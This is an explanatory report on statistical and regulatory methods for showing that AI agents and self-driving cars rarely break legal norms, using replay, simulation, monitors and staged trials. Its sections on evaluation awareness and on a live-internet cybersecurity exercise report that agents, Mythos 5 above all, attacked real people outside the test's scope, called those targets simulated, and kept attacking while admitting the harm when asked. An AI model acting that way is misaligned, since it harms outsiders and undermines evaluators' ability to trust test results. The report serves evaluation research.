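Replaying conversations is harder when the agent uses tools. If the new version requests a file that the old one never opened, the records contain no response to that request. Running the new version on the live system could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

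Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the replies an agent gets from its tools, and tested this method on records of about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. They then showed a third model pairs of endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also consult the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only versions of network services, that figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

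A simulated tool can return a realistic reply that is wrong about what the real tool would have done. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a company's use of simulation to screen customer-service agents before live trials. The simulation completed 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls. But the tools that change records were mock-ups, so the tests couldn't show what would happen in the real systems behind them. For the data-transfer agent, a mock server might report a successful transfer when the real software would have left a copy of the data behind.

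### Can models tell that they are in a test?

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by giving a separate instance of the model complete records of its conversations and asking whether each came from ordinary use or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations, many of which involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

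This shows that the model can identify a test when asked, but not that it considers the question while working, so the researchers also searched its reasoning for explicit statements that it was being evaluated. In two groups of tests for deception and cheating, such statements appeared in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The replayed conversations were much closer to real use, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure.

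A high detection rate matters for compliance only if detection changes what the agent does. The clearest recent evidence on whether it does comes from a test that went wrong.

### A test on the live internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity exercise with agents that had access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations that were outside the scope of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions:

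| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reported that they had not broken out of a closed environment. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Errors in some of the instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. The rate of 10 runs in 122 therefore doesn't estimate how often these models would do this in public use, where the safeguards are on.

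Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the incident added to earlier disclosures of AI models taking unauthorised actions against outside people, organisations and online services during cybersecurity evaluations.

Testing in a real environment revealed things that a simulation could easily have missed. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it to target people. Some agents also found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, which can't happen in a simulation that starts afresh each time. The 122 runs were therefore not fully independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, so the count depends on what one treats as a single violation.

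### What the agents answered and what they did

During the most serious run, Mythos 5 incorrectly described the real people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this explained its actions. They recreated the run in a simulation and edited the agent's summary of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that it was on the real internet and that its target was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the agent continue or asked it directly about the situation.

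After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples when the researchers also added a section telling it not to. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

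Testing whether a model can judge what is lawful has a serious problem. The model could classify every transfer in a lawyer's test set correctly and still make an unlawful one while trying to finish a difficult job.

The same result gives some support for using a separate checker, since the models judged an attack more accurately when asked about it than while pursuing the task. But the checker would need its own source of facts. With the original summary, Mythos 5 often answered direct questions wrongly too, because it treated weak clues as proof that the target was simulated. A checker that relied on the agent's notes could make the same mistake.

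The investigation also suggests that awareness of a test can change behaviour in either direction. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, behaved much better than the earlier ones. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its conduct, which generally led models not to attack. If so, its good results may not carry over to situations that don't look like a test. Mythos 5, by contrast, justified attacking on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

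For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says the situation isn't real. Some models also say this in real deployments. If the data-transfer agent sends personal data to a forbidden server during a test because the server "looks like part of a test", the company should count that as a violation, since the agent could wrongly think the same of a real server.

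## How much real operation is needed to show that violations are rare?

Once the job company has decided what counts as a violation, it has to decide what to divide the number of violations by. Suppose its agent made 100,000 data transfers last month. In 50 of them, the cheapest route ran through a country to which the GDPR prohibited sending the data, and the agent took that route five times. It broke the rule in 0.005% of all its transfers, or about once every six days, but in 10% of the transfers where it had an opportunity to break the rule in this way.

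The rate per transfer could also fall without any improvement in the agent. If the company added a fast server inside the EU, the agent would rarely choose a route abroad, so violations would become rarer even if the legal checker were no better. Rates per hour and per mile have the same weakness. They are still useful for estimating how many people a system will affect, but a norm that seldom applies, such as the one about stopped school buses, needs a rate based on the number of times it applied.

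The company should define an opportunity before it starts counting. Otherwise, it could later count every transfer of personal data as an opportunity and bring a rate of 10% back down to about 0.005%.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the agent has had *n* opportunities and no violations. If its true violation rate is *r*, the chance of getting through one opportunity without a violation is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *n* independent ones is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, set this chance to 5%:

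(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*r* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call it the *rule of three* and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

With 95% confidence, then, the violation rate is below 3/*n*. This means an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below 3/*n*, because that probability also depends on what was already known about the agent.

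| Opportunities without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

The care robot's enforcement software passed 750 test cases without an error, so its error rate on cases of that kind is probably below 0.4%. The limit for any single rule is higher because fewer cases test it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If the 750 cases were spread evenly over the robot's nine rules, each rule would have about 83 cases and a limit of about 3.5%.

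To show that violations occur in fewer than one in 10,000 opportunities, an agent needs about 30,000 opportunities without a violation. At 50 a month, the data-transfer agent would need 50 years. If it committed one violation, it would need about 47,000 opportunities in total.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation requires *independent* opportunities for a violation. If an agent moves one user's data 1,000 times on the basis of a single consent record, and the company recorded that consent wrongly, all 1,000 transfers would be unlawful. With a correct record, they might all be lawful, but they would provide little more evidence than one would.

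*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that allows or overrides a self-driving car's planned movements. In one scenario, Salako and Muhammad calculated how much confidence a cautious assessor could have in the monitor as its number of error-free decisions grew. When they allowed for some doubt about whether the decisions were independent of one another, confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero. A very long clean record could simply mean that the car had been driving in easy conditions, which tend to persist.

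The opportunities also have to be representative of those the agent will meet in use. The 750 randomly generated cases weren't, because real patients don't fall asleep or develop low blood sugar at random. The 0.4% limit therefore doesn't apply to a rehabilitation centre, even if the robot's sensors work perfectly.

Salako and Muhammad write that their results hold only between significant updates to the software or changes in its environment. If the company updates its agent every month, it has about 50 opportunities to test each version, which is enough to show a violation rate below about 6%.

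Finally, someone has to detect every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, if a company never checks for remote access from abroad, its agent's record will show no remote access violations even if some occurred.

### Why road testing takes so long

Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same formula in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as one opportunity, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about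 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That calculation assumes a perfect record. Suppose the cars do kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating this improvement at the same level of confidence, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety through test driving alone. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list discussion of the report, the computer scientist Martyn Thomas (2016) added that the cars would have to meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, equally often.

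These figures are so large because deaths are so rare. Reported crashes occurred 190 times per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need only 1.6 million miles without one, or about a month of driving. Many legal norms should be even easier to test if they apply often and the acceptable violation rate is about one in 10,000. An agent that has 1,000 opportunities a day to violate such a norm could reach 30,000 in a month.

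Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software in general in an older paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered systems such as aircraft controls, which might need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours, so seeing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

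Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also tested a possible shortcut. Engineers can plot how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, then extend the line until it reaches the target. For one program, the line reached the target after 23 bug fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would have taken about 340,000 years.

However, they found an exception for systems that receive few inputs. Such a system has fewer chances to fail during a mission, and engineers may be able to test its inputs much faster than they arrive. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 16 days. A legal checker for an unusual kind of transfer could qualify, since it can process years of cases in an afternoon.

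Butler and Finelli warn that testers also have to determine whether each answer is right, which may take longer than running the program. If a lawyer needed five minutes per transfer, labelling 30,000 transfers would take 2,500 hours, which is expensive, but a large company could afford it. The result would apply only to the checker, not the whole agent.

### Using what is known before the trial

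Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) responded with a method that uses this knowledge. One of the researchers later argued in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that their approach was more realistic because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first.

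In *Bayesian inference*, an assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. Choosing the prior is difficult, and the conclusion depends heavily on it when there are few or no failures. An assessor who chooses a prior for convenience may add assumptions that nobody can justify.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for much less. The assessor states an engineering goal, ε, and a probability, θ, that the system already meets it. They also set a lower limit on the failure rate, since even perfect software can't stop a tyre from bursting. Many different priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the system. After *n* opportunities without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a claimed limit *p* is at least

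θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

as long as *p* is higher than ε. The first term represents a system that only just meets its goal, and the last represents one that is only just worse than the claimed limit.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's example, with the goal of a car 100 times as safe as a human driver. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car met this goal would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who was 10% confident at the start would need 476 million miles.

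The same formula gives these results for an agent that should break a norm in at most one in 10,000 opportunities, with a goal of one in a million:

| Prior confidence that the agent meets its goal | Opportunities needed without a violation |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 7,500 |
| 50% | About 30,000 |
| 10% | About 52,000 |

The method therefore saves a lot of testing only if the assessor already has good reason to be confident. Zhao and colleagues accept evidence from simulations, the quality of the development process and formal verification of a car's safety systems. They suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults.

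For the data-transfer agent, evidence for the prior could include a proof that it never chooses a plan its checker has rejected, and a high score on cases labelled by lawyers. But a prior confidence of 90% would be hard to defend, because the prior has to cover the whole agent, including its records and the software that moves the data. Few compliance architectures have also been in real use for long enough to provide a track record.

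The method also cannot support a claim of a failure rate below the engineering goal, however much failure-free driving there is, because the assessor has provided no grounds for one. After a failure, it can require much more driving than a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely. To claim a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under the standard prior.

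An update can use up much of the saving. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles and its developer then releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, that version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the original did. The new version needs these miles because the assessor no longer has 90% confidence that the car meets its goal, only a weaker belief about how the two versions compare.

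### When the monitor makes mistakes

A company with 100,000 opportunities to check will probably use an automatic monitor to look for violations. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.1%, and the monitor detects 95% of violations but also flags 1% of lawful actions by mistake:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Lawful actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
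| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are real violations. A company that counted every flag would report a rate of 1.1%, which is 11 times too high. If it knows the monitor's error rates, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Here *f* is the share of opportunities that the monitor flags, *a* is the share of lawful actions it flags by mistake, and *s* is the share of violations it detects. In the example, the result is (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

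When violations are much rarer than false alarms, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the company estimated the false-alarm rate at 1.05% instead of 1%, it would calculate a violation rate of only 0.05%. An estimate of 1.1% would produce a negative violation rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 lawful cases, more than the company has.

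Having people review all 1,094 flags would work better. They would find the 95 real violations and discard the false alarms, so the company would no longer need to know the false-alarm rate. It would still need random audits of unflagged cases to find out how many violations the monitor missed.

These audits have to be large. If lawyers checked a random 1,000 of the 98,906 cases and found no violations, there could still be almost 300 among the rest, three times as many as the monitor caught. To lower that upper limit to about ten, they would have to check around 26,000 cases. The company could reduce the work by auditing risky cases more often, such as transfers outside the EU, as long as cases that were more likely to be selected counted for less in the total. It should still sample some ordinary cases, because a monitor with no rule about remote access will miss those violations in ordinary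 cases too.

The company should also count missed violations separately from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who knew only that their monitor had made an error with assessors who also knew which type. In one case, those who knew the type needed about 1,000 times as many further correct decisions to regain their confidence. An assessor with incomplete records can therefore be far too optimistic, even when trying to be cautious.

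Salako and Muhammad also point out that a monitor's interventions are hard to judge because they change what happens next. If a car brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have been unnecessary. Researchers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in a simulation. A rejected data transfer is easier to judge, because a lawyer can read the plan and decide whether the transfer would have been unlawful.

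### Making rare events common

If violations occur mainly in unusual situations, researchers can test those situations more often than they occur in real use and then correct for having done so. This is called *importance sampling*. The estimated violation rate is

(1/*n*) × Σ *v*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

where the sum covers all *n* tests. For each tested situation *x*, *v* is 1 if the agent breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't, *P* is the probability of that situation in real use, and *q* is its probability in the test.

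Suppose that in one in 1,000 real requests, a user withdraws consent while the agent is working. The company runs 10,000 tests and includes a withdrawal in half of them. The agent breaks the norm in 100 of those 5,000 tests and in none of the others. Each violation has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or two violations per 100,000 real requests.

That estimate depends on the figure of one in 1,000 being right. If users withdraw consent during one request in 100, the true rate is ten times as high. The company also ran only 5,000 tests without a withdrawal, and finding no violations in them is compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.06%, 30 times the estimate. Importance sampling works best when researchers already know where violations are likely.

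Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used the method on self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated cars around the tested car to drive normally most of the time but make a dangerous move at selected moments. On a simulated two-lane highway, this raised the crash rate from about one in six million short drives to one in 300. After weighting each crash, they obtained the same crash rate as ordinary simulation. They needed about 91,000 drives on average to estimate it to a set precision, compared with 190 million for ordinary simulation. They also tested a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic.

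Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match those from their model of normal traffic. They built that model from recordings of real driving, but any mistake in it will carry over into the estimates. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout where one car may fail to yield to another. If the simulation gets the usual distances between cars wrong, it can underestimate how often cars crash.

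The weights can also make the estimate unreliable. If a situation is much more common in real use than in the tests, a single violation there gets a huge weight and can dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) warns that importance sampling can become very inefficient in complex traffic because the results vary so much, and that many existing methods can handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

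The weighting also requires researchers to know how likely they were to choose each test. SEED-SET's results can't be weighted this way because it searches for the scenarios that best fit a stakeholder's criterion rather than drawing them at random with known probabilities.

### Dilemmas that never occur in a trial

An agent could go through an entire trial without facing a dilemma. If the data-transfer agent met none in 30,000 transfers, the company could conclude that dilemmas probably occur in fewer than one in 10,000 transfers, but it would have learned nothing about what the agent would do when it faced one.

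It can estimate the two parts separately:

rate of wrong choices in dilemmas = (how often dilemmas occur) × (how often the agent chooses wrongly in one)

The first part has to come from records of real operation. For the second, the company can stage dilemmas and judge the agent's choices against a policy it declared in advance. If the agent followed the policy in all of 300 varied dilemmas, its error rate in dilemmas like those would probably be below 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives fewer than one wrong choice per million transfers. Since each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, confidence in the combined figure is only about 90%.

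When the records contain no dilemmas, estimating their frequency from more common events can give too low a figure if those events tend to happen together. Suppose a server fails during one in 1,000 transfers, and in one in 100 the only backup is abroad and the user hasn't consented to its use. If these events were unrelated, they would coincide in one in 100,000 transfers. But a flood that knocks out one server in the EU may also knock out its backups nearby, leaving only the foreign one. The agent could then face thousands of dilemmas in an hour after years without any, and if it handled one wrongly, it would probably handle most of the others wrongly too.

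The company should therefore publish the agent's error rate in staged dilemmas as well as the combined figure, because the relevant limit for a user whose data is on the failing server is 1% rather than one in a million.

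## How can real-world tests be staged lawfully and safely?

The job company could stage its failing-server dilemma with invented users and dummy data. A test can reveal a real violation only if the agent is able to commit one, and if the test used real people's data, a wrong choice would send someone's data abroad unlawfully or lose it for good.

The same problem arises in ordinary operation. To show that an agent breaks a norm in fewer than one in 10,000 opportunities, the company needs to observe about 30,000 opportunities without a violation. Over that many opportunities, an agent exactly at the limit would commit about three violations on average, and one that broke the norm 1% of the time would commit about 300 if nobody stopped it. The company therefore has to catch bad agents before giving them that many opportunities, and do the rest of its testing within the law.

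### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act has rules for testing *high-risk* AI systems "in real world conditions" before release. These include many systems used in hiring, education and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The Act lists placing targeted job advertisements as a high-risk use, so a program that recommends jobs may be high-risk. It is less clear whether an agent that only moves data for that program is high-risk too. If it isn't, these testing rules don't apply to it, but the GDPR still covers every transfer made during a test.

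The main conditions are in Articles 60 and 61, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the amendments marked:

| Question | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Who may test? | The company developing the system, alone or with companies that plan to use it. It must be based in the EU or have a legal representative there. |
| Who approves the test? | The market surveillance authority in the country where the test takes place, which must approve a written plan. If it doesn't reply within 30 days, the approval is automatic, unless national law doesn't provide for this. |
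| How long can it last? | No longer than necessary, and at most six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first and explains why. |
| Do people have to consent? | Yes, in advance, after learning about the test's purpose, conditions and length. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. There is an exception for some law enforcement tests. |
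| Who supervises? | Qualified people with the authority to step in. It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. |
| What if something goes wrong? | The company must report serious incidents, and must reduce the risk immediately or else suspend or end the test. It is liable for any damage. |

The time limit restricts what a trial can show. With 50 opportunities a month, the data-transfer agent would have 300 in six months and 600 in a year. With no violations, the trial would put the agent's violation rate below 1% after six months or below 0.5% after a year, and both limits are far above one in 10,000.

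Article 60 also allows companies to send test data outside the EU only with appropriate legal safeguards. An unlawful transfer by the agent could therefore breach the conditions of the test as well as the GDPR. Deleting the foreign copy might not undo the transfer, because someone could already have read the data. Having a person approve each transfer abroad beforehand is safer.

Consent affects the results too. People who agree to take part may worry less about privacy than other users and may already have agreed to more transfers, which would give the agent fewer opportunities to break the rules. A user whose data the agent has mishandled has a good reason to withdraw and ask for deletion, which could remove the evidence, so the company should keep a count of violations that doesn't identify anyone.

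Under Article 57, a company can also test a system in a *regulatory sandbox* for a limited time, following a plan agreed with the authorities that can include real-world tests. If the data protection authority actively supervises the test and gives guidance, a company that follows the plan and guidance in good faith won't be fined under data protection law. The company remains liable to users for damage, and the authorities can suspend the test. The official text on EUR-Lex gives each member state until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with others.

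A new Article 60a lets member states set up their own frameworks for real-world tests of cars, aircraft and machinery. These frameworks must include most of the conditions in Article 60, but not the requirement that decisions be reversible, which a moving car couldn't always meet. One condition they must include is informed consent from the subjects of a test. A passenger can easily consent, but Article 60a doesn't specify whether a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car is a subject.

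### Which dates apply, and what happens after release

The extended testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most duties for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

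Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, following a written plan for collecting and analysing data on their performance throughout their lifetime. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for these plans. The article hasn't been postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk have, so in practice it will matter mainly from December 2027.

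Monitoring under Article 72 is meant to check whether a system still meets the AI Act's own requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. A company might satisfy Article 72 without counting unlawful data transfers. A monitoring plan for a compliance architecture should therefore name the norms it will monitor and define what counts as an opportunity to break each one.

### What the substitutes for full exposure leave out

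Researchers can make parts of a test real while keeping people out of danger:

| Substitute | What stays real | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded cases | Past requests and events, in the combinations in which they occurred | Anything that would have happened differently because of the agent |
| Shadow mode, in which the agent sees live inputs but its decisions have no effect | Current records, network delays and the timing of events | The consequences of its decisions |
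| Stand-ins for people, such as dummies, actors or invented user accounts | The agent's sensing and its actions | Natural behaviour and real stakes |
| Mixed reality on a test track, in which a real car drives among simulated road users | The car's computer, brakes, tyres and road surface | Detecting real road users, and their behaviour |
| Limited authority, in which a person approves important actions | Real users and the effects of approved actions | The effects of rejected actions, and what happens without supervision |

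Feng and colleagues drove a real car on test tracks among simulated traffic, a method called mixed reality. Testers can stage a dilemma at full speed this way because a virtual pedestrian can't be hurt. But the software has to send the pedestrian's position to the car, so the test doesn't show whether the car's cameras would have detected a real one. A foam dummy on a moving platform does test the cameras, but it won't hesitate or jump back as a person might, so using both methods covers more than using either alone.

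Replay doesn't show how people would react to new software, because they move exactly as they did in the recording. Suppose a human driver slowed down and a pedestrian then crossed. If the new software keeps the car at the same speed in the replay, the recorded pedestrian still steps out and the car hits them, though a real pedestrian might have seen that the car wasn't slowing and waited. Replay can also hide a violation. If the recorded pedestrian waited because the human driver was going fast, they will still wait when the new software slows down, even if a real pedestrian would have taken that as a cue to cross.

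Once the agent departs from the recorded actions, the rest of the recording is unreliable. If a new version of an agent makes the same choice as the old one in 98% of steps, and the steps are independent, it will stay on the recorded path throughout a 10-step task about 82% of the time (0.98<sup>10</sup>), but throughout a 100-step task only about 13% of the time. Replay is therefore better suited to single decisions, such as whether to allow a transfer, than to long tasks.

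Shadow mode uses live events, but people still react to whoever is in control. A self-driving system that runs silently while a person drives meets only the situations that the person's driving creates. If it planned to pull out in front of a cyclist, engineers could record that as a mistake, but they wouldn't learn whether the cyclist would have braked or what the system would have done next.

People also react to software agents. Suppose the data-transfer agent correctly refuses to send a file abroad, and an employee who needs it for a deadline emails a copy to a colleague there. The company has then broken the law even though the agent obeyed it. In shadow mode, the refusal has no effect, so the employee has no reason to look for a way around it. To find out how often this happens, the company has to let some refusals take effect and then look for copies sent by other routes.

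Human approval can hide the agent's mistakes. If one in 1,000 of its proposed transfers is unlawful and a data protection officer catches 90% of those, only about one in 10,000 completed transfers will be unlawful. That rate would rise tenfold if the officer stopped checking. The company should therefore judge the agent by its proposals. It should also test the officer, because someone who has approved hundreds of lawful transfers may stop reading them carefully. The company could mix unlawful proposals involving invented users into the real ones and count how many the officer approves.

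### The UN scheme for automated driving

Vehicle regulators have written several of these methods into a single scheme. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). There are two sets because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. Countries such as the US can adopt the Global Technical Regulation through their own laws, while UN Regulation No. 185 covers the official approval of vehicles.

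A summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main parts of the Global Technical Regulation. They fit together roughly like this:

1. In simulation, manufacturers can run large numbers of scenarios, including ones too dangerous to stage.
2. On a test track, they can put a real vehicle in selected situations and compare its behaviour with the simulation.
3. On public roads, the vehicle meets traffic that nobody has scripted.
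4. Assessors audit the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and dealing with hazards.
5. After release, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports serious events to the authorities.

The manufacturer uses the results to argue that the vehicle is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the session, Japan's representative told the forum that the regulations rely more on this argument, the safety management system and in-service reporting than on fixed tests with pass marks. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to build a car that does well on one known test course and badly elsewhere. But two authorities could read the same evidence and reach different decisions.

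Parts of the scheme might have helped with Waymo's school bus problem. An audit could have examined how the company decided what to retest after changing its prediction software. In-service reporting would have helped only if the company had to report an illegal pass that hurt nobody. The rules require reports of "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, so that would depend on whether such a pass counts as significant.

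The scheme was still new in autumn 2026. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July as the date the rules would enter into force. That seems early for Regulation No. 185, because the treaty behind it normally gives countries six months to object. Guidance on interpreting both sets of rules was due for further discussion in September (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of a framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

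### How do engineers know that a simulator is accurate?

Simulation is cheap enough to cover thousands of cases, but its results are useful only if the simulator behaves like the real world in the ways that matter. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment proposed in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools they use. To find those limitations, engineers can compare the results of the same test run in the simulator and on a track.

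For example, they might want to know whether a car stops before the white line at a red light. They measure ten stops from 50 km/h on a wet track and recreate each one in the simulator. For each pair, they calculate

*d* = simulated distance from the line − measured distance from the line

Suppose *d* averages 0.7 m, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The simulator makes the car look better than it is, because it puts the car 0.7 m further back from the line on average. The engineers could allow for this by accepting a simulated stop only if the car is at least this far from the line:

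0.7 + (2 × 0.4) = 1.5 m

If the differences follow a bell curve, a car that stops exactly 1.5 m short in the simulator would stop before the real line about 98% of the time. Ten stops give only a rough estimate of the average and spread, so cautious engineers would use a larger margin or measure more stops.

The engineers also need to set some measurements aside. If they adjust the simulated tyres until the simulator matches the ten stops, those stops are no longer independent evidence, and they have to check the adjusted simulator against new ones. Even then, the result applies only to similar conditions, so stops on a wet track at 50 km/h are weak evidence about braking on ice or at motorway speeds.

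A simulator can model a car's braking accurately but not its camera. If the camera misses 12 of 1,000 real red lights in low sun but only 2 of 1,000 simulated ones, the simulator understates the risk of missing a light sixfold. Even if the totals matched, the camera might be missing real lights because of glare and simulated ones because of a rendering error, so engineers would also need to compare which lights it missed.

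Regulators haven't settled how accurate a simulation has to be before it can replace a physical test. GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants at a workshop on the subject were still discussing levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins.

The mock servers used to test a data-transfer agent need similar checks. The company can send the same instructions to a mock server and to a real one holding dummy data. It should then compare the data stored on each server as well as the replies, in case only the real one has kept an extra copy.

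### A programme for the data-transfer agent

The job company could move its agent towards full operation in five stages, assuming that participating users give it about 50 opportunities a month to make an unlawful transfer:

| Stage | Failures it can detect | To pass | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lawyers' test set | Wrongly encoded rules and mistakes in applying them | The checker approves none of 300 unlawful transfers, blocks at most 15 of 300 lawful ones and refers every unsettled case to a person | It approves an unlawful transfer |
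| 2. Replay of three months of transfers on a test network | Missing records, unexpected combinations of events and leftover copies | The agent makes no unlawful transfer in 150 opportunities, and every file ends up where its records show | It makes an unlawful transfer, or leaves the recorded path in more than one task in ten |
| 3. Shadow mode for two months | Out-of-date records and permissions that change during planning | The agent makes no unlawful choice in 100 opportunities, and its facts are right in 300 randomly selected transfers | It makes an unlawful choice, or any of its decisions takes effect by accident |
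| 4. Limited authority for four months | Faults in real transfers, and ways that staff or users get around the agent | The agent proposes no unlawful transfer in 200 opportunities, and it carries out 300 randomly selected transfers as planned | It proposes or makes an unlawful transfer, or the officer approves a planted one |
| 5. Full operation with random audits | Rare failures and changes over time | The stage has no end, but after a year auditors should have found no violation in 600 opportunities or in 3,600 other transfers | Auditors confirm a violation |

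In the first stage, the limit on blocked lawful transfers prevents a checker that rejects everything from passing. If the checker fails, the lawyers should label new cases for the next attempt, because the programmers could otherwise write rules that fit only the cases they have seen.

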